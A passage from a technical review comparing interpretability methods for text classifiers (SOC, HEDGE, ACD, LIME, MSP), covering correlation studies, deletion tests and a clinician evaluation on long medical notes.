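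These numbers are higher than those of Jin and colleagues mainly because Tsang and colleagues used only the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores, and leaving out the middle raises the correlation. If scores and labels follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.66 over all phrases becomes about 0.85 over the top and bottom 10%. Tsang and colleagues also tested each method on different phrases, the ones it had scored highest and lowest. They report similar results for other cut-offs, so the ranking does not seem to depend on using 10%.

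ArchAttribute's success complicates the case for sampling. The method is similar to Direct Feed, which had a word ρ of only 0.201 on the BERT model of Jin and colleagues. Both methods score the phrase without its context. ArchAttribute also subtracts a constant baseline, but this barely affects a correlation. The main difference is that Direct Feed switches off BERT's attention to the other words, while ArchAttribute replaces them with a neutral token. Apparently, how the context is removed matters a great deal, and a well-chosen token can work as well as twenty sampled contexts.

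The two BERT models may also have been trained on different data. Jin and colleagues kept the labelled phrases of SST-2 out of training. If the BERT model in the Archipelago experiments was trained on such phrases, a fragment among underscores would have been much closer to its training data, which would have helped ArchAttribute more than SOC.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the words that a method considers most important and measures how far the prediction falls. The usual measure is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For $M$ texts, it is

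$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\,p(\hat y \mid x_i) - p(\hat y \mid \tilde x_i^{(k)})\,\right],$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $\tilde x_i^{(k)}$ is the text without its top $k$% of words. A larger number means that the method found words the classifier relied on. Unlike the correlations, this test involves the classifier itself, and no method can do well just by agreeing with people.

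Deletion tests have the opposite bias, however. Removing "interesting" from "the film is not interesting" makes the prediction less negative, so a deletion test gives a higher score to methods that count "interesting" as evidence for the negative prediction, as occlusion does but SOC does not. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that AOPC tends to favour methods based on erasing words.

Chen, Zheng and Ji compared HEDGE with other methods, using $k = 20$, on SST-2 and IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews. They included CD and ACD but not SOC or SCD. For 100 IMDB reviews, they also showed nine Amazon Mechanical Turk workers the phrase of at most five words that each method ranked most important, and asked them to guess the LSTM's prediction. KernelSHAP and SampleShapley in the table both estimate Shapley values.

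| Method | AOPC, SST-2 LSTM | AOPC, IMDB LSTM | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.630 | 82% |
| CD | 0.384 | 0.495 | not tested |
| ACD | not tested | not tested | 68% |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.764 | 85% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.360 | 0.542 | 56% |
| SampleShapley | 0.450 | 0.757 | 78% |
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.783 | 89% |

Chen, Zheng and Ji write that CD's poor results confirm the weakness Jin and colleagues had found in it, but this does not follow, because leave-one-out depends on context more than CD does and still beats it on both datasets. The low scores count against CD, but context dependence is an advantage in this test.

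Context also helps in the guessing task, because knowing what a phrase did in that review makes it easier to guess the prediction from that phrase. The workers could read the review too, but they seem to have relied on the explanation. When HEDGE explained BERT, they correctly guessed only 75% of its predictions. Because 97% of those predictions were correct, people who relied on the review should have done much better.

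Chen, Zheng and Ji also ran a test that bears more directly on composition. They took the most important phrase in a text, scattered its words at random positions among the remaining words, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, averaged over 100 shuffles. If the words of a phrase interact, separating them should change the prediction. For the LSTM, the probability fell by 0.020 on SST-2 and 0.050 on IMDB with HEDGE's phrases, and by 0.015 and 0.038 with ACD's. For BERT with HEDGE's phrases, it fell by 0.124 on SST-2 and 0.103 on IMDB, so BERT seems to rely much more on words being next to each other. None of the comparisons here includes this test for SOC or SCD, although it would suit them better than deleting single words.

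Ju and colleagues ran deletion tests on BERT with SST-2 and MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They also left out SOC and SCD. Averaged over the datasets and two ways of removing words, probability fell by 47.9 percentage points for ACD, 52.5 for leave-one-out, 54.7 for HEDGE and 62.5 for LIME. Their trees, which can join distant words, produced falls of 63.6 points when built on leave-one-out and 68.5 when built on LIME.

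In their ablation, Ju and colleagues merged words at random and did slightly better on SST-2 than with plain leave-one-out. They suggest that random groups in short sentences often contain a meaningful combination by chance. On MNLI, random merging gave almost no improvement. A small improvement in AOPC on short reviews is therefore poor evidence that a tree groups words into the right phrases.

Of the deletion tests, only the one by Chen, Li and colleagues includes SOC, and it leaves out SCD. They explained BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, another set of short film reviews:

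| Method | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 10% padded | 20% padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.102 | 0.117 | 0.149 | 0.153 |
| HEDGE | 0.087 | 0.134 | 0.084 | 0.194 |
| Ju's trees with leave-one-out | 0.062 | 0.117 | 0.061 | 0.119 |
| Ju's trees with LIME | 0.075 | 0.195 | 0.076 | 0.193 |
| Poincaré Explanation | 0.304 | 0.352 | 0.364 | 0.313 |

SOC beats the three older tree methods when 10% of the words are deleted, but mostly trails them at 20%. On TREC, a task of classifying questions by the type of answer they need, SOC scores 0.087 with 20% of the words deleted, compared with 0.079 for HEDGE and 0.220 for Poincaré Explanation. Overall, SOC is about average among the older methods, on a test that does not suit it.

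Poincaré Explanation's large lead calls for caution. Its word scores start from leave-one-out scores, which tend to do well on this kind of test, and then subtract two distances whose weights the researchers tuned. The results for the older methods also look too low. With 20% of the words deleted, the leave-one-out trees of Ju and colleagues lowered the probability by 0.563 in their own test on SST-2, nearly five times the 0.117 that Chen, Li and colleagues found for them on similar reviews. The two groups may have computed AOPC differently, or the later group may not have used the best settings for the older methods. Chen, Li and colleagues also say that their method is twice as fast as SOC, but they list no running time for SOC.

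### SOC on long medical notes

The networks in all these tests date from 2018 or earlier. In *Extend and Explain*, Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022) tested SOC on a later one, a version of the transformer Big Bird that can process 32,768 tokens at once. Big Bird saves memory by letting each position attend to only some of the others. The researchers trained it on medical records to predict diagnoses and compared SOC with their own Masked Sampling Procedure (MSP).

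MSP divides a text into blocks of ten tokens, masks each block with a probability of 10%, and repeats the masking many times. A block's score is the average fall in the predicted probability when the block is masked, minus the average fall when it is not. For example, if the probability falls by 0.30 on average when the block is masked and by 0.10 when it is not, the block scores 0.20. Like SOC, MSP averages over changed contexts, but it changes the whole document rather than a window and needs no language model.

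Two clinicians independently judged whether 1,200 blocks from hospital discharge summaries were informative for making a diagnosis, without knowing how each block had been chosen. MSP and SOC each supplied 400 blocks, all among that method's five most important for a diagnosis, and the other 400 were chosen at random. MSP selected about 1.7 times as many informative blocks as SOC. One of these mentioned amiodarone, a drug doctors mostly use for atrial fibrillation, which was the diagnosis in question.

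Stremmel and colleagues argue that a good language model will sample words similar to the original ones, so SOC will hardly change the context. This might explain the difference, and it is a reasonable concern for medical notes, which are so repetitive that much of the removed text can be inferred from the rest of the document. A more basic problem is that SOC replaced only ten tokens on each side of a block, while the median summary had 1,430 tokens. Nearly all of the context stayed the same, so in this setting SOC was closer to ordinary occlusion than to a context-independent score. If a summary mentions pneumonia five times, removing one mention may change little, and SOC will then give each mention a low score.

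MSP also needs far less computation than SOC. Stremmel and colleagues masked each block about 100 times with MSP, which takes about 1,000 runs of the model, whatever the length of the text. SOC with 100 samples needs 200 runs for each block, so a summary of 1,430 tokens, which has 143 blocks, needs 28,600 runs. They report that MSP was up to 100 times faster.

The clinicians judged whether a block made medical sense, so this test again measures agreement with people, and a classifier may rely on text that no doctor would find informative. The test does show that the settings used for short reviews do not carry over to long documents. None of the comparisons described here applies SOC or SCD to a large generative language model, and their published SCD results go no further than BERT.
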